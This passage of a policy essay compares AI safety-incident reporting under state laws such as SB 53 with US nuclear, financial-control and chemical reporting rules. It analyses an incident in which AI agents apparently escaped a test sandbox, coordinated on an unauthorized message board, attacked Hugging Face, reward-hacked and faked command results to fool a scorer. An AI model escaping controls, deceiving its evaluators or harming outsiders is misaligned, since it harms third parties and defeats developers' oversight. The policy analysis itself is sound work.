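One way to define a finding away is to read the category narrowly. A company can classify the dead filter as a traffic-routing fault, which makes it an engineering matter rather than a safeguard failure. Larger events leave similar room for interpretation. Lindsay told the legislators that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and that OpenAI considers several factors, including whether a model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. He declined to classify the Hugging Face incident while the investigation continued. Under a test like this, a company might argue that agents attacking an outsider were still working on their assigned task, so nobody had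 lost control of them.

Another way is to accept the finding's category but rate it as less severe. The company could grade the dead filter as minor because it was off for only three weeks and the logs show no attack. The NRC draws a similar line. It has four severity levels and, below them, "minor" violations, which the plant must correct but inspectors do not normally document. The NRC decides which violations are minor, whereas under the state AI laws the developer makes the first judgment, and the state may never hear about an event that the developer decides is below the threshold.

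A company can also treat a finding as a research observation. OpenAI attributes much of the Hugging Face attack to reward hacking, or completing a task in an unintended way to earn a higher score. Researchers have studied this behavior for a decade, and a developer that found a new case in its logs could add it to a dataset or a draft paper without asking whether a control had failed. OpenAI went further by describing the incident as a "warning shot" and publishing a technical report on what had gone wrong.

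The last way to define away a finding is to say that it happened only because the test was unrealistic. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its public products, and Lindsay told the legislators that the conditions did not represent normal deployment. A developer can check such a claim by repeating the test under normal conditions. When OpenAI did this after the incident, it found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence about the product, but the incident still matters because the damage happened during testing, and a developer will go on testing models with reduced safeguards.

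Because any of these descriptions may be accurate, a law can't simply forbid them. But redefining a finding leaves more evidence than cutting the red-team budget, since the company still has a record of what happened. An auditor could sample the findings a developer judged unreportable and compare the facts with the labels.

### The Hugging Face incident under the state definition

The Hugging Face incident shows how much the existing definition leaves open to interpretation. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board over a week in July, and 700 of them joined the attack.

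Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require harm. The attack killed or injured nobody and caused far less damage than the definition of catastrophic risk requires. That leaves the deception category, which applies only if all four of its parts are present.

The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena examined the case in July, nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, published on August 27, contains stronger evidence of deception. Agents looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately faked command results. However, all the fakes the investigators saw were tests that were easy to spot, and agents "only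 rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Most of the effort went into fooling an automated scorer, and the definition does not make clear whether fooling a developer's scoring software counts as deceiving the developer.

The deception must also have served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents certainly got around controls, since the test was supposed to keep them off the internet. But a lawyer for the company could argue that they did so by exploiting software flaws, and that they faked the records to get a better score. The state could reply that developers monitor their models partly through transcripts, so tampering with transcripts is itself subversion.

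The behavior must have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the requirement is arguably met, because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill on a set task in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". But in its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described an evaluation that prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation by complex routes, and a company could argue that this is close enough for the exclusion to apply.

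Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part to satisfy. The financial harm was limited, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI concluded that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The word "increased" also requires a baseline. If the models already had these abilities in June, a developer could say that the July incident revealed a risk without increasing it.

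Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. That was more than two weeks before the evidence of faked records came out. A spokesperson later told the outlet that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the hearing, loosely summarized the duty as covering incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, which leaves out the deception category.

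A definition with several uncertain parts makes it easier not to report, because doubt about any one part is reason enough. Suppose a company's lawyers thought each of the four parts had a 70% chance of being met and treated them as independent. The chance that all four were met would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%, and the lawyers could advise in good faith that no report was due. Arnold and Llerena make the related criticism that deciding whether an incident involved deception, or shows a greater risk to the public, often takes information that only an investigation would produce, though reporting is supposed to be how the government gets that information. They would make loss of control and deception sufficient grounds for a report but not necessary ones.

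OpenAI did not use the definition's leeway. It announced its role publicly, and its leaders later called for SB 53 to be strengthened, Mission Local reports. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier and was investigating it, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would classify an incident that no outsider had noticed.

### Evidence from financial controls

No one has measured how often AI developers leave known weaknesses unreported. The closest measured parallel comes from company accounting. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, requires public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year and disclose any material weaknesses, the most serious grade. Internal controls are the checks that keep accounts accurate, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment can't also record it. Like a safeguard, a control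 can fail unnoticed until someone checks it or something goes wrong. Management can avoid disclosing a weakness by grading it as less than material.

It is usually impossible to count the weaknesses that companies fail to report. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, got around this by starting with companies that later restated, or corrected, their published accounts. They kept the cases in which they could link the error to a weak control, then checked what each company had reported at the time.

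Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness, and the others had stated that their controls were effective, according to Rice and Weber's summary of their paper (2011). The share fell over time. Reporting was less likely among companies that were larger, needed outside capital, used one of the biggest audit firms or paid their auditors more for other services. It was more likely when the auditor put in more effort, or when the company had recently changed its auditor or managers, was in poor financial health or had a history of control problems. Rice and Weber conclude that incentives to detect and disclose problems matter even when reporting is mandatory.

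A low reporting rate would be less troubling if companies faced consequences afterward for failing to report. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) tested whether they do, using 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Before restating, 134 had reported material weaknesses and 525 had not. When they restated, 314 of the 525 acknowledged that their controls had been weak. So of the 448 companies that admitted a weakness at either point, about 30% had done so in advance, which is close to the earlier result.

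The researchers found that companies that had reported early were generally punished more than the other group, after allowing for the size of the error, how long it had lasted and how the stock market reacted to the restatement. *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the American Accounting Association's press release on the study, gives the figures.

| Outcome after the restatement | How much more likely for companies that had reported a weakness in advance |
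|---|---|
| Enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| Replacement of the chief executive or chief financial officer | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |

Rice and colleagues found that early reporters still fared worse among cases with evidence of intentional misreporting. They suggest that an early report makes it hard for managers to claim later that they did not know. As with the NRC's treatment of unaware plants, the company that looked does worse. The advantage goes to companies that can plausibly claim ignorance, and it may not extend to deliberate concealment. Global Compliance News warns that the Commission would quite likely take action against the individuals responsible if it found that a company had intentionally withheld a known material weakness.

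Every company in these studies had to restate its accounts, so the studies do not prove that reporting leaves a company worse off. They leave out companies that reported a weakness, repaired it and never published a wrong figure, which is the outcome the law is meant to produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting a weakness raises the later penalty by 10% but halves the chance of a restatement by prompting a repair. The company's expected penalty falls to 1.1 × 0.5, or 55% of what it was. If the company made the same repair without telling anyone, its expected penalty would fall to 50%, so it would still have a reason to fix the weakness quietly even though reporting is better than neglect.

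Rice and Weber found that companies that reported weaknesses were more often in financial trouble and more often had earlier control problems. Such companies may attract lawsuits and replace their managers whether or not they report. The later study accounted for several differences between the groups, but no comparison of this kind can rule out every other difference. Among the people who did not report, some had found the weakness and kept quiet, while others had never found it.

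AI developers differ from companies reporting under Section 404 in ways that could make them either more or less likely to report weaknesses. Section 404 reports are public, so shareholders' lawyers can read them, whereas reports under the state AI laws are exempt from public-records requests. That exemption should reduce the risk of lawsuits, but regulators could still use a report as proof of what a company knew. Accounting also has outside auditors who must examine the controls, and of the three states only Illinois plans anything similar for AI developers. Even with those auditors, about two-thirds of the companies in Rice and Weber's sample did not report their weaknesses. Restatements often reveal accounting errors, which gave the researchers a list of companies known to have had weak controls. Nobody can compile a similar list for AI safeguards, because a silent failure that no one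 exploits may never be discovered.

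## How US nuclear plants keep searching under a duty to report

US nuclear plants must report certain equipment faults even if the faults have harmed nobody, a kind of duty that the state AI laws mostly leave out. Plants have worked under this duty for decades, and their staff still look for faults every day, partly because most of what they find is not reported outside the plant and partly because the plant must run most of its tests.

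### Two tiers

The lower tier is internal. Criterion XVI of the NRC's reactor rules (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix B) requires a plant to promptly identify and correct failures, defects and other "conditions adverse to quality". For a significant problem, the plant must also find the cause, prevent a repeat and tell the appropriate levels of its own management. Criterion XVI does not require the plant to tell the NRC. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes the quality program that contains this duty a condition of every operating license.

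Plants comply through a corrective action program, an internal system for recording, ranking and fixing problems. Any employee can write an entry, and most plants encourage staff to record everything, including problems too small for Criterion XVI to cover. A technician who sees a damp patch under a pipe can record it without deciding whether it matters. Someone else ranks the entry, and a third person may work out whether the law requires a report, so the technician has little reason to worry that an entry will bring in the regulator.

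The upper tier consists of two rules. Section 50.72 requires the plant to notify the NRC by telephone within one, four or eight hours, depending on how quickly the NRC might need to act. Section 50.73 requires a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovery. eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the government's online text of section 50.73, lists the events and conditions a plant must report, including any that could have prevented a safety system from shutting down the reactor, removing leftover heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, or limiting the consequences of an accident.

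The words "could have" extend the duty to report to weaknesses, so plants must report a backup cooling system that would have failed in an emergency even if no emergency occurred.

A plant commonly records several thousand problems a year in its corrective action program, and some sites record more than 10,000, but a plant usually sends the NRC only a handful of licensee event reports a year. If a plant records 5,000 problems and sends five reports, one problem in a thousand reaches the NRC in writing.

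A licensee event report contains more than the short, plain description that the state AI laws require. It gives the cause of each failure if the plant knows it, similar earlier events at the same plant, the planned repairs, and the name and phone number of someone who can answer questions. It must also state how the plant discovered each failure, so the NRC can see whether the plant's own tests are finding its faults or they are discovered when something breaks.

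### One cracked valve

*Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors* (Travers, 2000) contains an example of how a single fault moves through the system. In the paper, the NRC's executive director asked the commissioners to approve new reporting thresholds.

Staff at a plant found a valve that still worked but whose stem had cracked three-quarters of the way through. In a plant with a corrective action program, the person who finds such a crack records it, and engineers assess it. In this case the engineers concluded that the crack would have kept growing and could have stopped the valve from working. They treated the valve's train, one of the duplicate sets of equipment in a safety system, as out of action, and the plant replaced the stem.

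The plant then looked for the cause. The valve's stem, installed years earlier, was made of an unsuitable material and cracked in the conditions around the valve. A similar valve in a different safety system had a stem of the same material, installed at the same time and exposed to similar conditions.

The plant's duty to report the crack depended largely on the second valve. If that valve's stem was also badly cracked, one mistake could have disabled equipment in two safety systems, and the plant had to send the NRC a licensee event report. The plant did not have to report the shared cause if the second stem was sound and routine maintenance would have caught any cracking in time.

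This is a small version of the problem critics raise about AI. Checking the second valve could create a duty to report, while a plant that only replaced the first stem might have nothing to report. But for a significant problem, Criterion XVI requires the plant to find the cause and prevent a repeat, which is hard to do without checking where else the material was used. An inspector who read the entry for the first valve could also ask about the others.

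The rule and Travers's paper contain other examples of where the threshold falls. All of the following belong in the corrective action program.

| What the plant finds | What it must send the NRC |
|---|---|
| A required test is overdue, but the equipment passes when staff run the test | Nothing |
| One pump fails, but a backup in the same system can do the job, and staff repair the pump within the time the license allows | Nothing |
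| One train has been out of action for longer than the license allows | A written report |
| Both emergency diesel generators have damaged bearings, though both still run | A telephone call and a written report |
| The same unsuitable material has badly cracked valve stems in two safety systems | A written report |

The diesel generators provide emergency power if the plant loses its outside supply. In the case Travers describes, an annual inspection found damaged bearings. The generators had been running beforehand, but the damage raised reasonable doubt that they could run for as long as an emergency might require, which made the condition reportable.

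### Tests the plant cannot skip

For much of a nuclear plant's safety equipment, the company does not choose how much to search for weaknesses, and outsiders can see how much it searches. The argument that mandatory reporting discourages searching assumes the opposite on both points.

Each plant's license includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working, the tests staff must run on it and how often. Plants typically start their emergency diesel generators about once a month, for example. These surveillance tests are meant to find silent failures. A generator that sits idle until an emergency can be broken for months without anyone noticing, as can a misuse filter that has stopped running on one channel.

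A plant that skips a surveillance test violates its license whether or not the equipment works. Skipping a test to avoid bad news is therefore itself a violation, and an inspector can detect it by comparing the schedule with the test records.

The reporting rule also does not require a report when staff notice that they have missed a test, run it late and find that the equipment works. Admitting a missed test therefore carries little burden, and the plant usually still gets the information that the test was meant to provide.

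The other check is the NRC's resident inspectors, who work full time at operating plants and can read the corrective action program. Travers wrote that the NRC expects plants to record violations of their technical specifications there and that the entries are "subject to NRC audit." An inspector may therefore come across a problem on any working day, even if it falls below the threshold for a formal report. A plant that recorded 5,000 problems one year and only 1,000 the next would have to expect questions about the drop.

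These arrangements make the argument's third premise false for equipment on the test schedule, because managers cannot avoid a report by canceling, for example, the monthly generator test. The first premise still holds, since the duty to report begins with discovery, and reporting still has drawbacks for the plant.

The third premise still holds where no schedule applies. One of Travers's examples is a diesel generator's control panel that lacks the supports it needs to withstand an earthquake. The generator would start in every monthly test, so the tests would never reveal the missing supports. Someone has to compare the panel with the design documents to find the problem. Plants have more discretion over how many engineers they assign to this kind of work, and a reporting duty could in principle discourage it.

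US nuclear plants have had compulsory tests and inspectors as well as reporting duties, so nobody can observe how much they would search under a reporting duty alone. They also have strong commercial reasons to find faults early, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing while it is off. Their record shows that intensive searching can coexist with mandatory reporting of weaknesses, but reporting may still deter some searching.

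### How the NRC set and revised the thresholds

The present system dates from NRC's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983), a rule that replaced differing reporting requirements in individual plants' technical specifications. By 1998 the agency had concluded from experience that the reporting thresholds needed to change. It published proposals, held public meetings and received 27 comment letters on the draft rule, 24 of them from plant operators. The resulting rule was NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000).

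The main aim of the amendments was to stop collecting reports that had little to do with safety. An NRC (2000) press release said the changes would help the agency and the plants concentrate on the most significant issues. Travers's paper estimated that complying with the existing rules took about 790 hours of work per reactor each year. The amendments would save about 200 of those hours annually, after each reactor's staff spent about 200 hours putting the new rules in place.

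The biggest deletion was a requirement to report any condition "outside the design basis of the plant", meaning any departure from the assumptions behind the plant's design. Many such departures were trivial. After the change, plants had to report a departure only if it met another criterion, such as seriously degrading a barrier that contains radioactive material.

The staff worried that this would hide faults that might recur elsewhere, so they first proposed requiring plant operators to report a significantly degraded component if similar components could have the same fault. Operators objected strongly that "significantly degraded" was too vague and that they would have to examine every failed component to decide whether it was reportable. The NRC replaced the proposal with the narrower criterion that governs the cracked valves, which applies only when one cause threatens equipment in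 two or more systems. It also excluded normal wear and shared dependencies that the approved design already allowed for.

The NRC also changed how the rule identified the systems it covered. The old rule required a report whenever an "engineered safety feature" switched on unexpectedly, and each plant's own safety documents determined which systems carried that label. Several plants did not give it to their emergency diesel generators, which matter greatly to safety, while most gave it to less important systems such as fuel building ventilation. Operators wanted to keep using their own labels, but the NRC wrote a list of systems into the rule so that a plant's duty to report no longer depended on them. The state laws now give AI developers the kind of discretion that the NRC removed, by letting them decide whether an event fits a category.

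The amendments also limited how far back a plant must look, requiring it to report an event or condition only if it occurred within three years of discovery. Operators had asked for two years, arguing that reports of older events did little for safety and that searching old records took a lot of work. The NRC kept three years because it tracked plants' performance over three-year periods. If staff realize that an unclear procedure might once have led operators to run the plant in a prohibited way, they can stop after checking three years of records.

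The limit reduces the burden of discovering an old problem, but a plant must still report a problem that exists today. A defect installed ten years ago and still present falls within the three years. Applied to AI, the same rule would require a developer to report a jailbreak that had worked since the model's release, but not to reconstruct failures in a model it retired long ago.

A commenter told the NRC that its reporting rules gave plants an incentive to disable safety systems during maintenance. The rules required plants to report when a safety system switched on because of a false signal, such as one caused by a dropped electrical lead, and a disabled system could not switch on. The NRC kept the requirement because it used the data to estimate equipment reliability, but it let plants report most false starts by telephone within 60 days instead of in writing. Travers argued that this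 "drastic reduction" in burden would weaken any incentive to disable equipment. The commenter cited no plant that had disabled equipment for this reason, so the exchange shows how the agency reasoned about the problem but not how common it was.

In their comments, operators also feared that reports on minor failures would make plants look worse than they were, because the NRC used some event reports to calculate a performance indicator for each plant. The agency promised to coordinate the reporting and indicator programs but kept requiring the reports. It also rejected the complaint that reports of false starts alarmed the public, replying that plants had been reporting them since 1983 and that it had seen no sign of undue alarm.

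NRC guidance from 1983, repeated in the 2000 amendments, also says that a plant relying on engineering judgment should report a condition if it is unsure whether the condition is reportable. Under SB 53, doubt tends to favor not reporting, because a developer must report an event only if it meets every part of the definition. A rule that developers should report when unsure would give lawyers less reason to advise against reporting when definitions are uncertain. It would also produce more reports of minor events, which may be tolerable only if each report is a small burden.

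The rule's vague wording continued to cause friction. One commenter complained that operators needed more than 100 pages of guidance to understand the rule, and the NRC answered that no rule could be precise enough to cover every situation. The agency later published another edition of the guidance, *Event Report Guidelines* (Lewin, 2013). Plants learn what "seriously degraded" means mostly from worked examples accumulated over decades of similar events, and AI regulators would begin with very few such examples.

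### Changes since 2025

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations. It also directed the agency to revise its inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process, to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks," according to NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. In June 2025, NRC staff sent the commissioners recommendations for focusing inspectors' time on issues more important to safety.

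The NRC has already made it easier for inspectors to drop doubtful minor issues without settling them. It has a process for setting aside issues of very low safety significance when it is unclear whether they fall within the rules that apply to a particular plant. In late May 2025, the agency expanded this process to cases where it is unclear whether the plant has met a requirement at all. The revision came within days of the order, so the staff had probably begun work on it earlier. A year later, Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) listed an overhaul of the oversight program among the agency's recent actions.

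The reporting rule changed more slowly. The version of section 50.73 in force in mid-July 2026 dated from 2007, and the NRC's newer rules for advanced reactors, also in the eCFR, keep the 60-day deadline and the three-year limit. But the agency has proposed changes to both tiers. In July 2026 the NRC announced what it called its most comprehensive update to nuclear plant licensing in decades. The NRC's meeting notice (2026) lists "Streamlined Quality Assurance Criteria" as part of the proposal. Appendix B covers quality assurance, so the final version could affect the corrective action program.

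A proposal in September would update the rules on reporting nonemergency events, clarify the rules on reporting defects, and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping, according to gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. The industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2018 to abolish immediate notifications for nonemergency events. In *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), the NRC agreed to consider the idea.

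The reporting changes were still proposals in late October 2026. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the first major reactor rule completed under the order covered the use of test data from government demonstration reactors, not reporting.

These reforms could affect searching in opposite ways. Raising the reporting thresholds would give plants even less reason to avoid finding faults, as long as the required tests remained. Less inspection would make it harder for the NRC to notice if a plant was searching less. If the agency does both, it will receive fewer reports and be less able to tell whether a plant that reports few problems is safe.

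### Davis-Besse and Watts Bar

The system's most serious failure involved a fault whose symptoms the plant had recorded many times. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a cavity about the size of a football. Coolant leaking through a crack had left boric acid on the lid, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure coolant. The leak had probably gone on for years.

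Staff had seen many signs. From about 1999, airborne rust particles clogged the radiation monitors' filters so quickly that workers had to replace them every day or two instead of about once a month. Boric acid repeatedly fouled the coolers that control the air temperature around the reactor. During a shutdown in 2000, staff photographed reddish deposits that had run down from the lid. They recorded these problems in the corrective action program, but the plant mostly treated each one as a separate maintenance nuisance. The NRC's inspectors, who had access to the same records, did not work out what was happening either.

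In terms of the four stages of discovery, the plant had the data and had noticed the anomalies, but nobody had recognized the weakness. The upper tier depends on that recognition, so the NRC received no report of the cavity until workers found it. A corrective action program can record every symptom without anyone connecting them.

In 2001 the NRC asked plants of this type about cracked nozzles, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the agency to let the plant run into February 2002 before inspecting its nozzles. The NRC later proposed a $5.45 million fine. In a 2006 agreement with prosecutors, the company paid $28 million and accepted that the government could prove that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. Even with inspectors on site, the NRC depended on the company for information about the lid's condition.

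Watts Bar, a Tennessee Valley Authority plant in Tennessee, shows a different failure. In March 2016 the NRC told the authority that a "chilled work environment" existed in the plant's operations department, which includes the control room. Staff there believed they could not raise safety concerns without risking retaliation. Federal rules forbid nuclear employers from punishing workers for raising such concerns, but the rules alone did not make staff feel safe doing so.

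A corrective action program covers only the problems that employees are willing to write down. At Watts Bar, the pressure not to report came from the company's own managers, so a higher reporting threshold would not have removed it. The NRC detected the problem by talking to employees, which suggests that an inspector who checks only written records could miss a company where staff have stopped writing problems down.

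A common complaint about corrective action programs is that minor entries swamp them, and those two cases point to different conclusions about it. Staff who must process thousands of trivial entries may overlook a serious one. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute encouraged plants to move entries that had no bearing on safety into other systems. That is reasonable, but someone might have classed Davis-Besse's clogged filters and dirty coolers as routine maintenance. Recording fewer small problems makes the list easier to read but removes some of the evidence that could reveal a large one. Davis-Besse's program failed mainly because nobody connected the entries, and software has become much better since 2002 at sorting through large numbers of short written records.

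### The effect of a threshold on the invented example

In the invented example from the discussion of the discouragement argument, a red-teaming campaign cost $0.4 million and had a 20% chance of finding a weakness worth $5 million to the developer. Every finding had to be reported, at a cost of $4 million, so the developer canceled the campaign. Suppose instead that the law has a nuclear-style threshold, and only one finding in ten is serious enough to report. The average cost of reporting falls to $0.4 million per finding, so a finding is worth $4.6 million on average. The expected benefit is 0.2 × $4.6 million = $0.92 million, more than twice the campaign's cost, so the developer runs it.

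The threshold also justifies most campaigns that are unlikely to succeed. A campaign of this cost now needs an 8.7% chance of success to be worthwhile, compared with 40% when the developer had to report everything.

One in ten is a cautious figure compared with the nuclear ratio, but the two are not directly comparable. A corrective action program records problems as minor as loose handrails and missing labels, while a red team's findings are more serious on average. The share of findings that cross the reporting threshold also varies with the target. If *s* is the share of a campaign's findings that the developer must report, this campaign is worth running as long as 0.2 × (5 − 4*s*) is greater than 0.4, which means *s* must be below 75%. A campaign with a 10% chance of success is worth running only if *s* is below 25%.

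A search for an unusual way to extract instructions for a biological weapon has a low chance of success, and almost anything it found would be reportable. The threshold therefore protects such a search least, although the public may want it most. The difference is smaller if a grave weakness is also worth more to the developer. If finding it were worth $9 million instead of $5 million, a campaign with a 10% chance would be worth running even if every finding led to a report, since 0.1 × (9 − 4) = $0.5 million. The threshold helps ordinary testing most, and searches for the most dangerous weaknesses need some other support, such as a requirement to carry them out.

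### What AI developers could copy

A nuclear plant has a known list of pumps, valves and generators, each with a defined job, but nobody can list every input that might defeat an AI model's refusal training. Developers also replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors.

But the most important nuclear threshold is based on four safety functions rather than a list of parts. A plant must report any condition that could have prevented a system from performing one of them. A regulator could similarly define four functions for an AI developer: refusing expert help with weapons of mass destruction, detecting a model that acts against its instructions, stopping a running model on command, and protecting the model's weights. The developer would have to report any weakness that could have caused one of these functions to fail, whatever its technical form and whether or not anyone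 had exploited it.

The nuclear treatment of backups would also apply to AI. If a jailbreak defeats a model's refusal training but the misuse filter still blocks the answer, the developer would record the finding and fix it without reporting it. If the same prompt gets past both, the safety function has failed, and the developer would report it. The finding on the cloud channel would be reportable, because the filter there was not working and the model answered a red-teamer's request for forbidden help. Regulators would have to be careful about treating AI safeguards as independent, because an attacker who disguises a request as fiction may get past the model and the filter for the same reason, just as one unsuitable material could have weakened valves in two safety systems.

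A regulator could require some AI tests on a schedule, much like the monthly generator test. A developer knows the few ways customers can reach its model, so staff can send a set of known bad requests through each one every day. They can also check daily that monitoring is running and that the command to stop a model works. These checks would have caught the dead filter within a day. As with a late surveillance test, a law could excuse a missed check from reporting if the safeguard passed when staff later ran the check.

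A surveillance test checks whether a device does a specified thing, while a search for new jailbreaks checks whether any attack will work. The closest nuclear parallel is cybersecurity, where the possible attacks are also endless. Under 10 C.F.R. § 73.77, a plant that discovers "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, failures and deficiencies" in its cybersecurity program must record them in its own corrective action program within 24 hours. The rule separately lists matters, mainly cyberattacks, that the plant must also report to the NRC by phone. An AI law on this model would require developers to log every jailbreak promptly, keep the log open to inspection and report only the jailbreaks that crossed a higher threshold.

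Copying only the reporting threshold would leave the third premise in place. None of the three state laws places an inspector at a developer or sets a schedule of safeguard tests. A developer that had to report only serious weaknesses would have less reason to stop looking for them, but it could still decide, unobserved, how hard to look.

The internal log might also be riskier for an AI developer than for a utility. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear accidents, operators give up most of their legal defenses after the gravest accidents, and the law caps their liability. Victims then don't need to prove negligence, so a record that the plant knew about a fault matters less to their claims. AI developers have no such arrangement, and in a negligence suit a well-kept list of known jailbreaks could become the plaintiff's best evidence.

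The nuclear rules also treat test results differently from the California definition. A plant does not have to report that a safety system switched on as part of a planned test. If the test shows that the system cannot do its job, the usual thresholds apply, and the plant must report a serious failure however it was found. SB 53's deception category exempts the failure itself if the evaluation was designed to elicit it. This protects the incentive to run such evaluations, but it lets developers leave unreported the failures that the evaluations are meant to find. The nuclear rules can require plants to report such failures without much loss of testing, because plants must run the tests anyway.

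## What reporting duties did to testing in other industries

Chemical makers, drug companies and firms that hold customers' data have had more freedom than nuclear plants to decide how much to test. There are a few measurements of whether a duty to report bad results changed how hard these firms looked for them, but more of the evidence comes from mathematical models or from the predictions of lawyers and industry groups, which deserve less weight.

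### Chemicals

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 US law, covers any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. The company must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The evidence need not be conclusive. According to *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), an essay by former EPA managers and other specialists, Congress was responding to a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers.

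The duty applies only to information a company has, so a company that never tests a chemical may have nothing to report. The act did little to make companies test. A manufacturer had to notify EPA before selling a new chemical, but it did not have to include any test data. EPA responded by developing ways to predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure. The agency also struggled to make companies run new tests on chemicals already on the market. Critics fear a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies must report the weaknesses they find but don't have to look for them.

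Of the more than 60,000 chemicals on the market in October 1991, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, could list only 16 that had completed EPA's testing process. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* reported that after twenty years many high-volume chemicals still lacked simple screening tests. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) criticized the act for placing most of the burden of obtaining data on EPA, and said a lack of information had led the agency to start a voluntary testing program with industry in 1998. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued more broadly in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that US law excuses firms from researching most of the harm their activities may do.

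None of this shows that the reporting duty caused the shortage. People knew little about most industrial chemicals before 1976 either. Tests were expensive, and a bad result could bring lawsuits whether or not the company had to report it. To isolate the effect of section 8(e), a researcher would need to know how many toxicity tests companies ran before and after the duty began. The available figure is the number of reports, which Auer and colleagues put at over 20,000 between 1977 and 2016, or more than 500 a year on average. Companies kept producing information that they had to report, but the count does not include the tests they decided against.

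### EPA's 1991 audit program

By 1991 EPA was worried about studies that companies had done but not submitted. Recent enforcement cases suggested that some companies had found serious effects and wrongly discounted them after weighing the evidence themselves. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) gives examples of reasoning the agency would not accept. A company could not set aside tumors in an animal study because its overall assessment was reassuring, or birth defects because the mothers had also been poisoned. It could not ignore the toxicity of a chemical still in development because it believed nobody was exposed. An AI developer could use similar reasoning to decide that a finding does not need to be reported.

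Companies argued that EPA's very high penalties discouraged them from auditing past studies and reporting what they found. This resembles the argument about red-teaming but is narrower, because an audit covers only experiments the company has already run. EPA denied that it had changed its interpretation of the law, but it offered a one-time program under which companies would search their files and report what they should have reported before, with penalties fixed in advance.

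Each late study cost $15,000 if it involved effects in humans and $6,000 otherwise, and no company would pay more than $1 million in total. In return, the company faced no further penalty for reporting those studies late. It had to accept that every study it submitted was a violation, give up its right to a hearing, and let EPA count the submissions as prior violations if it broke the rule again. If the company decided that a study was not reportable and EPA later disagreed, the ordinary penalties applied. EPA warned companies that did not take part that it intended to pursue violations actively.

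These terms gave companies a reason to report doubtful studies. Suppose a company has an old animal study that might be reportable, and the ordinary penalty for withholding it would be $1 million. Reporting it costs $6,000, which is less than the expected penalty if the chance of being caught is above 0.6%. The company reaches the $1 million cap at 167 such studies and pays nothing for any more, so a company with 1,000 late studies would pay an average of $1,000 each. Without the program, its lawyers would have had good reason to argue that each study fell outside the law, or to avoid searching the files.

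The original deadline for submissions was October 29, 1991. EPA (1991) later moved it to February 28, 1992, and let companies with large amounts of records ask for more time, but said it would look unfavorably on requests from companies that had sent nothing by late November. Since some companies needed months to review their own files, they had evidently not avoided research altogether.

An audit like this can bring in only existing studies, so it cannot reveal tests that companies decided not to run. Each submission is evidence that a company tested and then failed to report, whether because it hid the result, misjudged it or never reread it. The submissions therefore show that withholding was a problem, but they do not show whether the reporting duty also reduced testing.

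EPA later used a similar arrangement with a single company, Hewlett-Packard. In 1998 the agency accused the firm of several violations of the act. Hewlett-Packard paid $112,750 over a new chemical it had not notified EPA about, and agreed to audit its other facilities and pay fixed penalties for the violations it found, up to $600,000 in total. The audit found enough violations to reach that ceiling and produced nine reports of substantial risk. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, each would have been a million-dollar enforcement action without the ceiling. On that estimate, the ceiling saved the company more than $8 million on the nine reports alone.

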